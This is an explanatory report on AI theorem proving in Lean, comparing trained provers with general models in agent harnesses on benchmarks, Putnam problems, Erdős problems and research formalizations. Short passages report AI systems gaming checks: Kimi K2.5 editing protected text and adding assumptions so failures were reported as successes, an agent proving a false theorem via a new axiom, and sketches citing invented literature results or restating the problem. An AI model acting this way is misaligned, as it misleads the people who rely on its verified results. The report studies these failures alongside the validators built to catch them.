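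ProofBench, from the evaluation company Vals AI, gives a more direct comparison. According to Epoch AI, its leaderboard uses 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level, and models get Mathlib search, code execution and up to 40 turns on each. The private problems make it less likely that a model has seen the answers. These are selected results from Vals AI's *ProofBench leaderboard*, in a version that includes models from autumn 2026:

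| System | Type | Problems proved | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | General | 100% | $0.56 | 5m 48s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 100% | $0.96 | 5m 51s |
| Aleph Prover | Specialized | 100% | $9.35 | 18m 28s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General | 99% | $0.23 | 4m 45s |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | General | 89% | $0.17 | 6m 58s |
| Aristotle | Specialized | 86% | not listed | not listed |

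Aleph matched the best general models but cost about 17 times as much as Sonnet 5.5. Aristotle scored below Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model in the table. Several systems score at or near 100%, so ProofBench can no longer be used to tell which is strongest, but its results are strong evidence that trained provers are not generally cheaper for problems of this kind.

Lean Eval is a harder benchmark, where most problems require formal proofs of known theorems, including some major research results, and comparator checks every submission. A copy of lean-eval's standings from about June 2026 had ByteDance's Seed Prover first, with 45 problems solved. By November, lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* had AxiomProver first with 264. A team called Humanfia was second with 262, using software that coordinates many sessions of general models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Both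 had proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a famous geometry problem that mathematicians had only recently solved.

A lead of two problems is weak evidence of the value of specialized training. Entrants choose their own budgets and decide when to submit, so the gap could come from differences in time or money. Humanfia's people also prepared material for some runs, such as notes on the route and the relevant papers, so its score doesn't measure what general models do unaided. Nobody outside Axiom can say how much of AxiomProver's score comes from trained models and how much from its harness. The benchmark's maintainer used Aristotle to screen the problems and usually dropped any that it could solve in a single query. Lean-eval acknowledges that this puts Aristotle at a disadvantage.

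The case for trained provers is stronger for people who want to run a model on their own machines. Mistral AI releases Leanstral's weights under the Apache 2.0 license, which permits commercial use and modification. A company can therefore keep confidential code in-house, and a researcher can keep using the same version without the risk that a vendor will withdraw it. Running the model still requires substantial hardware, because all 119 billion parameters have to be stored even though few are active at a time. General models with open weights offer the same independence, so the advantage of specialized training here is efficiency.

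Specialized training also creates maintenance work. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) points out that Lean and Mathlib change quickly, so a system tuned to one version can soon lose much of its practical value. Seed-Prover 1.5, for instance, worked with Lean 4.22. A company can manage the problem if it keeps updating its system; Axiom's papers, for example, moved from Lean 4.26 in February 2026 to 4.31 in July. But a developer who uses a general model leaves most of the retraining to somebody else and only has to update the tools around it.

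## Numina-Lean-Agent: Claude Code as a theorem prover

In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a theorem prover that they built without training a model. It consists of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running the general model Claude Opus 4.5 with a set of tools for working in Lean. Their main argument is that a coding agent can already do most of the work around a proof, such as editing files and fixing errors, and that the prover improves whenever a company releases a better model. They released the prover in January 2026, and it matched the perfect score that AxiomProver had achieved on the 2025 Putnam problems a few weeks earlier. The machine-learning conference ICML later accepted the paper.

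### The tools

Claude Code was of little use for Lean when it first appeared. In *Claude Code* (Irving, 2025), a February 2025 thread on the Lean community's forum, one user described asking it to prove that 3 is not even. It ran Lean on its own file, but it couldn't fix its syntax errors and got stuck in a loop. Irving suspected that it struggled because it couldn't see the remaining goals at each point in a proof.

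The open-source package lean-lsp-mcp supplies that information. It lets an agent see the goals at any line of a file, read Lean's error messages, try several tactics at the same point, and search Mathlib. Numina-Lean-Agent combines this package with three more tools. One of them, LeanDex, takes a question in ordinary language and finds relevant theorems in Mathlib and other Lean libraries.

The second tool, the informal prover, writes proofs in English using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. One instance of the model proposes a proof, and another checks it three times and accepts it only if it finds no errors in any check. Otherwise, the first instance revises the proof and the process repeats, for up to 20 rounds. The third tool, the discussion partner, lets Claude consult other language models when it is stuck or unsure which strategy to try.

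Claude chooses which tool to use and when. ByteDance trained Seed-Prover 1.5 to make these choices, but Liu and colleagues relied on Claude's general training.

### The 2025 Putnam problems

Liu and colleagues used the same formal statements as Seed-Prover 1.5. They disabled web search and ran every step in sequence. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, before the December competition, so the model can't have seen the problems in training. The running times come from the paper's comparison of the four systems.

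| System | Solved | Missed | Longest successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | none | 2,040 minutes (A5) |
| AxiomProver | 12 | none | 518 minutes (A5) |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 | A5 | 540 minutes (B1) |
| Aristotle | 10 | A5, B4 | 420 minutes (B5) |

The budget was about $50 for each of ten problems, about $300 for B6, and about $1,000 for A5, which alone accounted for more than half of the roughly $1,800 total. Liu and colleagues say these figures indicate relative effort and are not exact. They give no matching costs for the other systems, so the scores don't show which prover would do best for the same money. With a limit of $50 per problem, Numina-Lean-Agent might have solved only ten problems, the same number as Aristotle.

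The running times are also hard to compare. Numina-Lean-Agent did one thing at a time, while AxiomProver used several agents, so AxiomProver's shorter run on A5 could have involved just as much computation. Numina-Lean-Agent was the fastest of the four systems on B1, at 55 minutes, and on B5, at 88 minutes. The paper understates its lead over AxiomProver on B5, because it lists AxiomProver's time as 254 minutes, while Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* gives 354.

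AxiomProver had solved eight problems by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days. Numina announced its results more than six weeks after the competition, which left more time for people to adjust the system. In Liu's announcement thread, Joseph Myers, one of the judges of AlphaProof's olympiad solutions, asked whether anyone had done so. He wrote that the result would be much more like a human-AI collaboration if people had chosen the budgets and the method for A5 after watching earlier attempts. Liu replied that the team had calculated the costs afterwards, and that the agent had decided on its own to move the difficult part of A5 into a separate file.

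The paper, however, suggests that people changed the system in response to a failure on A5. That problem depends on a lemma that alternating permutations, which rise and fall by turns, are the most numerous of the kinds under consideration. In several earlier experiments, the model had repeatedly got stuck on this lemma. Liu and colleagues suspected that its context had grown too long for it to follow instructions well, so they adopted subagents. A subagent worked only on the lemma, asked GPT-5.2 for an informal hint, tried to formalize the hint, and repeated the process until it succeeded. The agent may still have done all the proving itself, but the perfect score is weaker evidence of what it could do on a new set of problems.

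### How much came from the scaffold

Liu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without the informal prover, it solved only four problems: A1, A2, A4 and B3. With the informal prover it solved 11, and with subagents as well it solved all 12.

These results don't show that the scaffold, or harness, accounts for eight of the solutions, because the informal prover also added a second frontier model, Gemini 3 Pro, and the A5 subagent had help from GPT-5.2. The seven problems gained with the informal prover could be due to Gemini's mathematical ability, the repeated checking, or both. The paper does show that none of these models needed special training in Lean for the combination to work.

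A smaller experiment on B4 separates the two better. Gemini either revised one proof repeatedly or wrote a series of independent proofs, using the same number of calls. The agent completed the Lean proof in five rounds with revision but had not finished after ten with independent attempts. This suggests that the way the calls are arranged matters, though the evidence comes from only one problem.

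*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* makes the comparison on 100 Putnam problems from earlier years, using Opus 4.5. Letting the model revise a proof in response to Lean's error messages helped the most, far more than sampling up to 50 separate proofs. The next largest gain came from memory. An agent that kept its own notes on failed attempts proved 7% more theorems, at 20% lower cost, than one that saw its last five attempts in full. Search tools helped less. Among the models tested in the same scaffold, the stronger ones gained the most from it, so better models had not made the scaffold unnecessary.

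*Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici et al., 2026) reports an even larger effect with an older model. The system, from the company Axiomatic AI, first appeared in October 2025 and is unrelated to Axiom Math's AxiomProver. It gives Claude Sonnet 4 the lean-lsp-mcp tools, has a separate agent check the finished proof, and sends any errors back for another try. The table shows the share of theorems proved, with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 as an example of a model trained for Lean.

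| Problems | Sonnet 4 alone | Ax-Prover with Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 5% | 51% | 28% |
| Abstract algebra | 8% | 64% | 24% |
| Quantum theory | 40% | 96% | 61% |

However, Sonnet alone and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 each had to write a whole proof in one try, while Ax-Prover could make up to 200 calls to its model over 25 minutes. The results show how much feedback and tools help, but not whether a trained prover with the same help would do better. Breen and colleagues reasonably object that specialized provers often need hundreds of attempts to reach their published scores. On PutnamBench, Ax-Prover with the newer Sonnet 4.5 solved 92 of 660 problems with one run per problem, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 47 with 1,024 attempts per problem. But Hilbert, which combines a general model with a trained prover, solved 462 with a much larger budget.

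A newer Claude model needed less outside help on the 2025 Putnam problems. Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026), in *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, gave all 12 to Claude Code with Opus 4.6, without Gemini or GPT. They used Rocq, a proof assistant for which far less AI work exists than for Lean. The agent solved ten problems over 17.7 hours of active computing, at an estimated cost of $1,760. It failed on A5 and B6, the two on which Numina-Lean-Agent had spent the most. The main agent started 141 subagents and wrote their mathematical hints itself, a job that Numina-Lean-Agent had partly left to other companies' models.

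The harness still affected results later in 2026. *AutoformBench* (2026) compared Claude Code with the benchmark's common agent loop and examined 20 problems that only Claude Code solved. In 18 of them, both followed the same mathematical plan, but the common loop stopped with one or two gaps left. Claude Code did more editing and less searching, and its median cost was $56, against $120 for the common loop. These examples illustrate how a harness can make a difference, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does because they include only problems on which Claude Code won.

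### Formalizing a research paper

Numina-Lean-Agent's largest project was formalizing *Effective Brascamp–Lieb Inequalities*, a November 2025 preprint by Bénard and Weikun He. Brascamp–Lieb inequalities bound the integral of a product of functions in terms of the integrals of the individual functions. The preprint's main theorem gives an explicit upper bound on the constant in these inequalities. Weikun He was also one of Numina-Lean-Agent's developers, so the agent had help from someone who knew what the theorem should say.

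He and a Lean expert worked with the agent on and off for less than two weeks. They organized the project with a blueprint, a plan that breaks a theorem into smaller statements and records their dependencies. The agent tried to prove the statements in Lean and revised the blueprint when a step turned out to be wrong, vague or too large. The experts could also edit the blueprint and add hints. *Lea* (2026), which presents a system designed to give mathematicians more control, points out that experts can revise Numina-Lean-Agent's plan between runs but can't guide the work during a run.

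The result was more than 8,000 lines of Lean, including about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems that the agent introduced on its own. According to Liu, the agent wrote more than 90% of the code. That figure doesn't measure how much the experts contributed, since a short hint or a correction to the blueprint can save a lot of code.

The agent also corrected statements that it found to be false. One lemma gave the upper bound for a space of dimension zero, where every linear map has norm zero. The bound is a product that includes one of these norms raised to the power β/2, so if β is positive, the bound is zero and the inequality fails. The agent added the assumption β = 0 and a comment explaining why. The final theorem applies only to spaces of nonzero dimension, so this change didn't weaken it.

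Aristotle and Seed-Prover 1.5 already replaced faulty lemmas in their own plans, so Liu and colleagues overstate the difference when they say that earlier provers could not revise a statement in this way. But Numina-Lean-Agent can edit statements throughout a project, so its changes need review, which Weikun He could provide here.

The agent also doesn't always handle false statements well. Eric Wieser, one of AlphaProof's developers, tried the public demo on a theorem he had been planning to add to Mathlib, and the final proof relied on a new axiom. Wieser said he had probably stated the theorem incorrectly, and Myers confirmed that he had. It would have been more useful for the agent to report that the theorem was false as written.

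Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent's proofs of whole lemmas tended to be long and repetitive, although it usually wrote good code when it filled a small gap in a well-organized proof. Experienced Mathlib contributors often found its proofs too low-level and lacking in reusable structure. At the time of the paper, people were still simplifying the Brascamp–Lieb code. The agent also had trouble with types. Mathlib treats the real numbers and the nonnegative real numbers as separate types, and one proof failed completely because the agent couldn't convert between them. The proof succeeded only after a change to the workflow dealt with the conversions in advance.

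### Coding agents and faulty definitions

Mike Dodds of the software company Galois tried a simpler setup in 2025, using Claude Code to formalize a 2009 paper he had co-written on reasoning about concurrent programs. He had first tried models trained for Lean, but they only proved individual theorems, and much of the work was choosing definitions, reorganizing code and working out why something had failed. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how Dodds had Claude plan the work, directed it one stage at a time, and wrote almost no Lean himself. They got about halfway through the plan, with 2,535 lines of code. Installing lean-lsp-mcp partway through made the agent noticeably better at proofs. Dodds (2025) likened the experience to spending a lifetime building highly engineered machines and then being overtaken by a much cruder one.

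Even so, he thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. The most damaging mistakes were rare misunderstandings that caused no error in Lean. The agent wrote them into comments and later relied on those comments, so undoing one could mean reworking a lot of code. More than 60% of the code consisted of definitions, which Dodds trusted much less than the proofs. He also warned against experimenting with such an agent on a computer that holds important data. By default, Claude Code asked for permission before each command, but users could approve commands in advance.

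People make mistakes in formal statements too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested coding agents on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks. For each task, an agent turns an English description into a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. The agent then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. The agents found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references, and CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding.

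A common error was to write "and" where the intended meaning was "if ... then". For example, "every number is a position in this list and has a positive entry there" is false for every finite list, even if all its entries are positive. The intended condition is "if a number is a position in this list, then the entry there is positive". Other references left out conditions, which made them too easy to satisfy. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 produced verified programs for 34 of the flawed tasks, so a successful proof often did not reveal the problem.

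Under CLEVER's own rules, Claude Code completed at most 59 of the 161 tasks. The best system in the original study, which used earlier models and a ten-minute limit, completed one. Sosso and colleagues also let the agents prove programs correct against specifications the agents had written. Claude Code then succeeded on 96% of the tasks that had no fatal defect, counting a success only if the specification was a reasonable reading of the English description. The agents judged this themselves, but the researchers inspected Claude's judgments and found them reliable.

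In an earlier experiment, the same researchers compared Numina-Lean-Agent with plain Claude Code, which had Lean tools and written instructions but no informal prover or discussion partner. Both used Opus 4.5 and were given the specifications and programs. On tasks without known errors, Numina-Lean-Agent proved all 32 from CLEVER and 159 of 183 from another benchmark, VERINA. Plain Claude Code proved 31 and 136, and Aristotle, a trained prover, proved 28 and 132. The informal prover and discussion partner therefore helped on VERINA, but Claude Code matched or beat Aristotle without them.

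The main CLEVER study also showed that letting an agent edit files freely can cause problems. In early runs, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight general model, often changed parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone. It sometimes added an assumption to the theorem it had to prove, the same kind of edit that had repaired the Brascamp–Lieb lemma. Some of these edits caused failures to be reported as successes, until the researchers added a check that restored the original text.

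That check can't help when the original text is wrong. One problem that Baudart and colleagues gave Claude Code, A3, is about a game in which a player with no legal move loses. The first formal version allowed a strategy of never moving, which the agent used to prove trivially that the second player wins. It later spent about nine hours trying to prove a stricter version before concluding that the formalization was fundamentally flawed. The researchers then pointed it to AxiomProver's version, which requires each player to make a valid move, and it found a correct proof in about an hour.

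## AlphaProof Nexus: a test of what the specialized prover adds

Numina-Lean-Agent and the trained provers differ in their models, tools and budgets, so their scores don't show how much the special training adds. Google DeepMind ran a more direct test. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a framework in which the general model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes Lean proofs, with or without AlphaProof as a tool. The team built four agents, ran the most elaborate one on hundreds of open problems, and later ran all four on the Erdős problems it had solved. The preprint came out in May 2026. *Science* published the work in October, according to 张 (2026), in *深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题*, a news report from China's Science and Technology Daily.

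### The four agents

Each agent starts with a proof sketch, a Lean file that states the theorem and still has `sorry` somewhere in the proof.

Agent A, the basic one, is a set of independent subagents. In each session, or episode, Gemini reasons about the problem and edits a Lean file with a search-and-replace tool. Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns any errors. If the proof still has gaps when the episode ends, Gemini writes what it has learned into the file as a comment, and only the file carries over to the next episode. When one subagent completes a proof, the others stop.

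Agent B can also send gaps in the sketch to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. Proofs go directly into the file, while disproofs and failure messages go to Gemini. AlphaProof ran in its low-compute search mode, typically limited to 400 simulations per goal, and without the test-time training it had used at the 2024 olympiad.

Agent C doesn't use AlphaProof, but its subagents share a database of sketches and build on each other's work. The design comes from AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves programs by generating variants and keeping the best. Lean can't be used to judge which of two unfinished proofs is more promising, so to compare sketches, a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks seven at a time by plausibility, clarity and novelty. Software converts the rankings into Elo scores, as used in chess. A sketch rated 1520 should rank above one rated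 1480 about 56% of the time.

To choose the next sketch to work on, the software takes the 64 with the highest ratings, rescales their ratings to a number *q* between 0 and 1, and picks the one with the highest value of

$$q + 0.2\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i V_i}}{v+1}$$

Here *v* is the number of times it has already picked that sketch, and the sum is the total number of picks so far. After 100 picks, a sketch that has never been picked gets a bonus of 2, which outweighs any difference in rating, while one picked nine times gets 0.2. AlphaProof's search uses a similar formula to choose single tactics.

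Agent D combines the shared database with AlphaProof and stores AlphaProof's result for each goal, so that subagents don't repeat each other's work. DeepMind chose this agent for the open problems because it had done well on competition benchmarks, where simpler loops were still weak when the project began.

### Edit markers and the validator

Comments in the Lean file mark the parts that an agent may change. The agent can add lemmas, definitions and proof steps between `EVOLVE-BLOCK` markers, and can replace an expression, such as the answer to a question, between `EVOLVE-VALUE` markers. It cannot change the rest of the file, including the theorem.

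The value markers let an agent look for an object and a proof about it at the same time. In one optimization problem, the developers marked the schedule that sets an algorithm's parameters at each step. Agent D found a new schedule and proved that the algorithm's error after *t* steps shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, a faster rate than in the previous bound.

A validator enforces these limits by checking after each episode that the target theorem is unchanged. If the check fails, agent A goes back to its previous sketch, and agent D keeps the new one out of the database. A finished proof must also pass SafeVerify, a tool that compares it with the original statement and rejects forbidden axioms, much as comparator does. The markers would not be enough without this check, because the first editable block comes before the theorem and an agent could in principle try the `IsGreatest` trick there.

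Gemini's only tools were the editor and, in agents B and D, AlphaProof. Lean ran in isolated containers. Gemini, a general model, therefore had about as little access as AlphaProof had on its own, and much less than Claude Code had in Numina-Lean-Agent. It could not have added an assumption to the target theorem, as Kimi K2.5 did in the CLEVER experiments. But if an agent restricted in this way finds that the target is badly stated, it can't fix the statement, and a person has to.

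### Problem 125, step by step

Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The set A + B contains every sum of a member of A and a member of B. Erdős problem 125, open since 1996, concerns how common these sums are. The share of numbers up to N that belong to A + B may keep rising and falling as N grows, and the lower density is the lowest level this share keeps returning to. The corrected version of the problem is whether the lower density is positive.

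The Lean statement has a slot for the answer, inside value markers, and the agent must prove that its answer is equivalent to "the lower density is positive". An agent that fills in `False` therefore has to prove that the lower density is zero. As in the Riemann hypothesis example, an agent could fill the slot with the question itself, so somebody also has to check the answer.

Tsoukalas and colleagues illustrate the process with one episode from an agent that could call AlphaProof. The prompt contained three earlier attempts, with Elo scores between 1480 and 1520, and a current sketch that assumed the answer was `True`. After about five minutes of reasoning, Gemini changed the answer to `False` and wrote a new sketch. AlphaProof proved three bounds on the sizes of the sets in ten minutes but could not prove the main lemma, that the lower density is zero. Gemini concluded that this lemma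 was too big for one step, so it added two smaller lemmas, one on finding nearly equal powers of 3 and 4 and one on the gaps in A + B at that scale, and rewrote the main lemma to follow from them. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved all six goals in less than three minutes.

The proof relies on nearly equal powers of 3 and 4, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The last five base-3 digits of a number in A contribute at most 121, and the last four base-4 digits of a number in B contribute at most 85. The sum of the two numbers is therefore roughly a multiple of 243 plus at most 206, which rules out about one number in seven. The multiple is also restricted, because the leading digits of the two numbers add up to a smaller member of A + B. The gaps at one scale therefore add to the gaps at smaller scales.

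This estimate fails for large numbers because 243 and 256 are not equal, so the proof uses larger powers of 3 and 4 whose ratio is closer to 1. Such pairs always exist because log 4 / log 3 is irrational. Each step reduces the share by at least 1%, so repeating it brings the share arbitrarily close to zero. The share could still rise again between these scales, so the upper density, the highest level it keeps returning to, may be positive.

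### Nine problems out of 353

DeepMind ran agent D on all 353 Erdős statements in the Formal Conjectures repository as of early February 2026, with a limit of 3,000 episodes each. The agent proved nine. The developers did not choose the statements, although problems that are easy to express in Lean are more likely to be in the repository. Runs lasted hours or days without human help, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*. Experts on the team then checked that each Lean statement matched the original problem.

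The nine statements come from seven numbered problems. Two are variants of the main question, and Erdős did not pose one of them. Another result, on problem 846, also follows from an argument mathematicians had already published, and an internal OpenAI model found it independently. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* compares the 2.5% success rate with Terence Tao's estimate that AI succeeds on one to two percent of Erdős problems.

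The two questions that had been open for 56 years are both parts of problem 12, and the answer to the second implies the answer to the first. They ask how dense an infinite set can be if none of its members divides the sum of two larger ones. Agent D built such sets out of widely separated blocks. It gave each block its own odd prime, which divides every number in that block, while every number in a later block leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by it. If *b* and *c* are larger than *a* and at least one of them is in a later block, *b* + *c* leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by the prime for *a*'s block, so *a* can't divide *b* + *c*.

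To handle three numbers in the same block, the agent also chose the members so that no three are evenly spaced. This was unnecessary, because the numbers in a block are so close together that *b* + *c* is always more than 2*a* and less than 3*a*, which means *a* can't divide it. Lean checks only that an argument is valid, so it doesn't detect unnecessary steps. After DeepMind shared the proofs, participants in the online discussion noted that a small change to a construction in the original 1970 paper would also have answered both questions.

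Other proofs were much simpler. The variant of problem 138 concerns W(k), the smallest number such that every red and blue coloring of the numbers from 1 to W(k) contains *k* evenly spaced numbers of one color. The question was whether the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit. The agent took a coloring of the first W(k) − 1 numbers with no such sequence and added *k* more numbers one at a time. It colored each new number red, or blue if red would complete a red sequence of length *k* + 1. If both colors were ever blocked, the red and blue sequences responsible would have to share an already colored number, which is impossible. The gap is therefore at least *k*.

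The agent also worked on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini picked 500 from a list of 2,649, choosing interesting ones that were not famous and looked suitable for automated proof. It then translated them into Lean. A software upgrade ruled out eight. Agent D proved 44 of the remaining 492, counting only those that people judged correctly formalized and previously unproved. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that the two conjectures they describe in detail had probably received little attention.

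Before trying a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the Lean definition of the sequence gave the right first few terms. For example, one sequence counts the nonempty subsets of {1, ..., *n*} whose average is a whole number. There are five for *n* = 3, so a definition that gives any other value is wrong. This check catches errors in the definition but not in the conjecture about the sequence, so people still had to review the results.

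The successful Erdős proofs each cost a few hundred dollars in computation. That figure excludes the 344 failed attempts, and the paper gives no total for the whole search. If all 353 attempts had cost $300 each, the search would have cost nearly $12,000 per solution.

### Two misunderstandings about density

Problems 125 and 741 used the word "density" without saying which kind. The first formal versions used natural density, which exists only if the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set approaches a single value as N grows. Agent D answered both questions under that reading. The developers then changed the statements to use lower density in problem 125 and upper density in the first part of problem 741. The agent solved the new versions too.

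In problem 125, the correction made the result stronger. A set with lower density zero can't have positive natural density, but a set with positive lower density can also lack a natural density, if the proportion of integers up to n that it contains doesn't converge as n grows.

In problem 741, the correction reversed the answer. The question is whether every set A for which A + A has positive density can be split into two parts so that adding each part to itself also gives a set of positive density. Under the strict reading, the agent proved that this is not always possible. Thomas Bloom then observed that Erdős had probably meant upper density, and under that reading the agent proved that such a split always exists. Lean accepted both proofs because both were correct, but identifying the question Erdős probably meant took someone who knew the subject.

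Something similar happened with problem 57 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent could not immediately prove that version. A numerical search found a possible counterexample, the developers wrote the statement in Lean, and the agent proved that the counterexample works. People contributed much more to this result than to the Erdős proofs.

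### How the failed attempts went wrong

The developers also looked at the highest-rated sketches for a random sample of the problems that agent D did not solve. Often, the agent had written a proof that looked nearly complete but rested on one unproved lemma, which restated the original problem in slightly different words. The agent still did this when told not to.

In several other cases, the sketch relied on unproved lemmas that the agent described as known results from the literature. The developers checked and found that these results did not exist. Each invented result left a visible `sorry` in the Lean sketch, but a reader of an ordinary English proof could easily miss one, because mathematicians often cite results without proving them.

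These sketches had the best Elo scores for their problems, even though the raters were instructed to mark down any sketch that left out the central idea. A language model's rating of an unfinished proof is a poor substitute for a finished proof, though it may help direct a search.

### All four agents on the nine problems

After the main run, DeepMind tested each agent on the nine statements that agent D had proved. It ran agents A and B on each problem 100 times, with one subagent per attempt, and divided the attempts into ten groups of ten. A group counted as a success if any of its attempts succeeded. Agents C and D, whose subagents work together, had ten attempts per problem, with ten subagents per attempt. Every attempt had a limit of 48 hours. The table shows the success rates from the paper's charts, with averages added.

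| Problem | A: basic loop | B: loop with AlphaProof | C: loop with evolution | D: everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 12(ii) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 26 (variant) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 138 (variant) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| 741(i) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 741(ii) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
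| 846 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Average | 88% | 89% | 69% | 80% |

Agent A solved all nine, although its result on problem 125 is based on a single successful group. Adding AlphaProof to the basic loop had little effect on the success rates. It had more effect in the evolutionary agents, raising the rate on problem 125 from zero to 50% and doubling the rate on problem 138. Evolution without AlphaProof did not beat the basic loop on any problem.

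Each agent had only ten tries at each problem, so some of these differences may be luck. On problem 125, agent D succeeded five times and agent A once. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 14% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. On problem 152, A succeeded eight times and D once, and the corresponding probability is about 0.5%. The best evidence for a difference between the two therefore favors A, the simpler agent.

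The paper plots the costs without printing the amounts. The average cost of a proof was under $25 on problem 741(ii) for every agent, and it reached several hundred dollars on harder problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues give these comparisons:

- A and B cost about the same on four of the six problems in the main chart, while B was more efficient on 12(ii) and 125.
- C and D cost more per attempt than A and B.
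- D was two to five times cheaper than A and B per proof on problems 125 and 138, and about half as cost-efficient on the others.

The dollar amounts for B and D exclude the cost of AlphaProof, about $60 per problem. According to the paper, including it would not change the comparison by more than the margin of error.

AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine problems, even with about 64 TPU-hours each, more than twice what it used as a tool. Two weaker general models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also solved none in agent A's loop, with 100 attempts per problem and a 24-hour limit. Giving AlphaProof to Gemini 3.0 Flash did not help, because AlphaProof could fill gaps in a good plan but could not make up for the lack of one.

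The comparison covers only problems that agent D had already solved. It shows that AlphaProof was not necessary for any of them, but it can't show which agent would have solved the most of the original 353, because it leaves out any problem that D missed and A could have solved. Problem 152 suggests that there may be some. D solved it in the main run but in only one of the ten later attempts, so D was probably lucky the first time and may have been unlucky on similar problems that A would usually solve. On the other hand, A would probably have missed problem 125 in a single run with ten subagents. Determining which agent solves more would require running A on all 353 problems.

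### Are simple loops replacing trained provers?

Tsoukalas and colleagues conclude that there is "an ongoing shift from specialized trained systems toward simple agentic loops" as language models improve. This conclusion combines a claim about training with a claim about the harness, and the evidence for each is different.

The results on training clearly favor the general model. The system solved none of the nine problems when a weaker model replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, but still solved all nine without AlphaProof. However, DeepMind tested AlphaProof only in its low-cost mode, without test-time training. AlphaProof might solve more with the largest budget from its earlier tests, 500 TPU-days per problem. At the hourly price implied by the Nexus figures, that would cost about $26,000 per problem, which would be hard to justify for hundreds of open questions. Gemini may also owe some of its skill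 to Lean proofs in its training data.

The case for simple harnesses is weaker. The database and the Elo ratings did not justify their cost on most of the nine problems, and agent D with only one subagent did worse than the basic loop. But on problem 125, where the basic loop struggled most, the full agent had the highest success rate and cost less per proof. The developers expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. That is plausible, since simple loops looked too weak to use when they planned the project, but it is still a forecast. Agent A also needs a frontier model, many parallel attempts and a strict validator, despite its simple design.

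张 reports that a commentary in the same issue of *Science* declared that the era of AI for research-level mathematics had arrived. That could be true whichever kind of system does the work, so it doesn't support the claim about simple loops. Aarhus University comes closer to supporting that claim when it describes the strongest current systems as typically harnesses built on general models. But this is not an independent view, because the Aarhus mathematician Gergely Bérczi co-wrote the Nexus paper.

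A later benchmark gives a better idea of how far one fixed loop can go. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* gave five AI models the same harness and $300 per problem on 68 open Erdős problems, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the other four solved none. The problems were harder than a typical entry in Formal Conjectures, so the score is not comparable with agent D's 2.5%. Because every model used the same harness, the test also does not show whether a tool like AlphaProof, or a shared database of sketches, would have helped on problems this hard.

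## Claude Code formalizes Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Unlike AlphaProof Nexus, which was looking for an unknown proof, the agents had to turn a known but famously difficult argument, and much of the research behind it, into code that Lean would accept.

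Anthropic announced the result on September 4. The agents ran in a harness based on Claude Code, using an internal research model that the company calls general-purpose and roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They produced about six billion tokens of output. The finished proof has about 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib, and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

### The argument in outline

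Claude followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. A solution for one exponent gives a solution for each of its divisors, so it is enough to rule out exponent 4 and the odd primes. For a prime p, the argument starts by assuming that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ has a solution and derives a contradiction:

1. The solution defines an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), known as the Frey curve.
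2. Certain points on this curve have a pattern of symmetries called its mod p representation. Results of Barry Mazur show that this representation doesn't break up into smaller ones.
3. Wiles's method shows that the curve is modular, which means that its arithmetic matches that of a modular form, a highly symmetric function. The method starts from a theorem of Langlands and Tunnell about the prime 3 and switches to the prime 5 where 3 doesn't work.
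4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that a cusp form of weight 2 and level 2, a particular kind of modular form, must exist. There are none, so the solution can't exist either.

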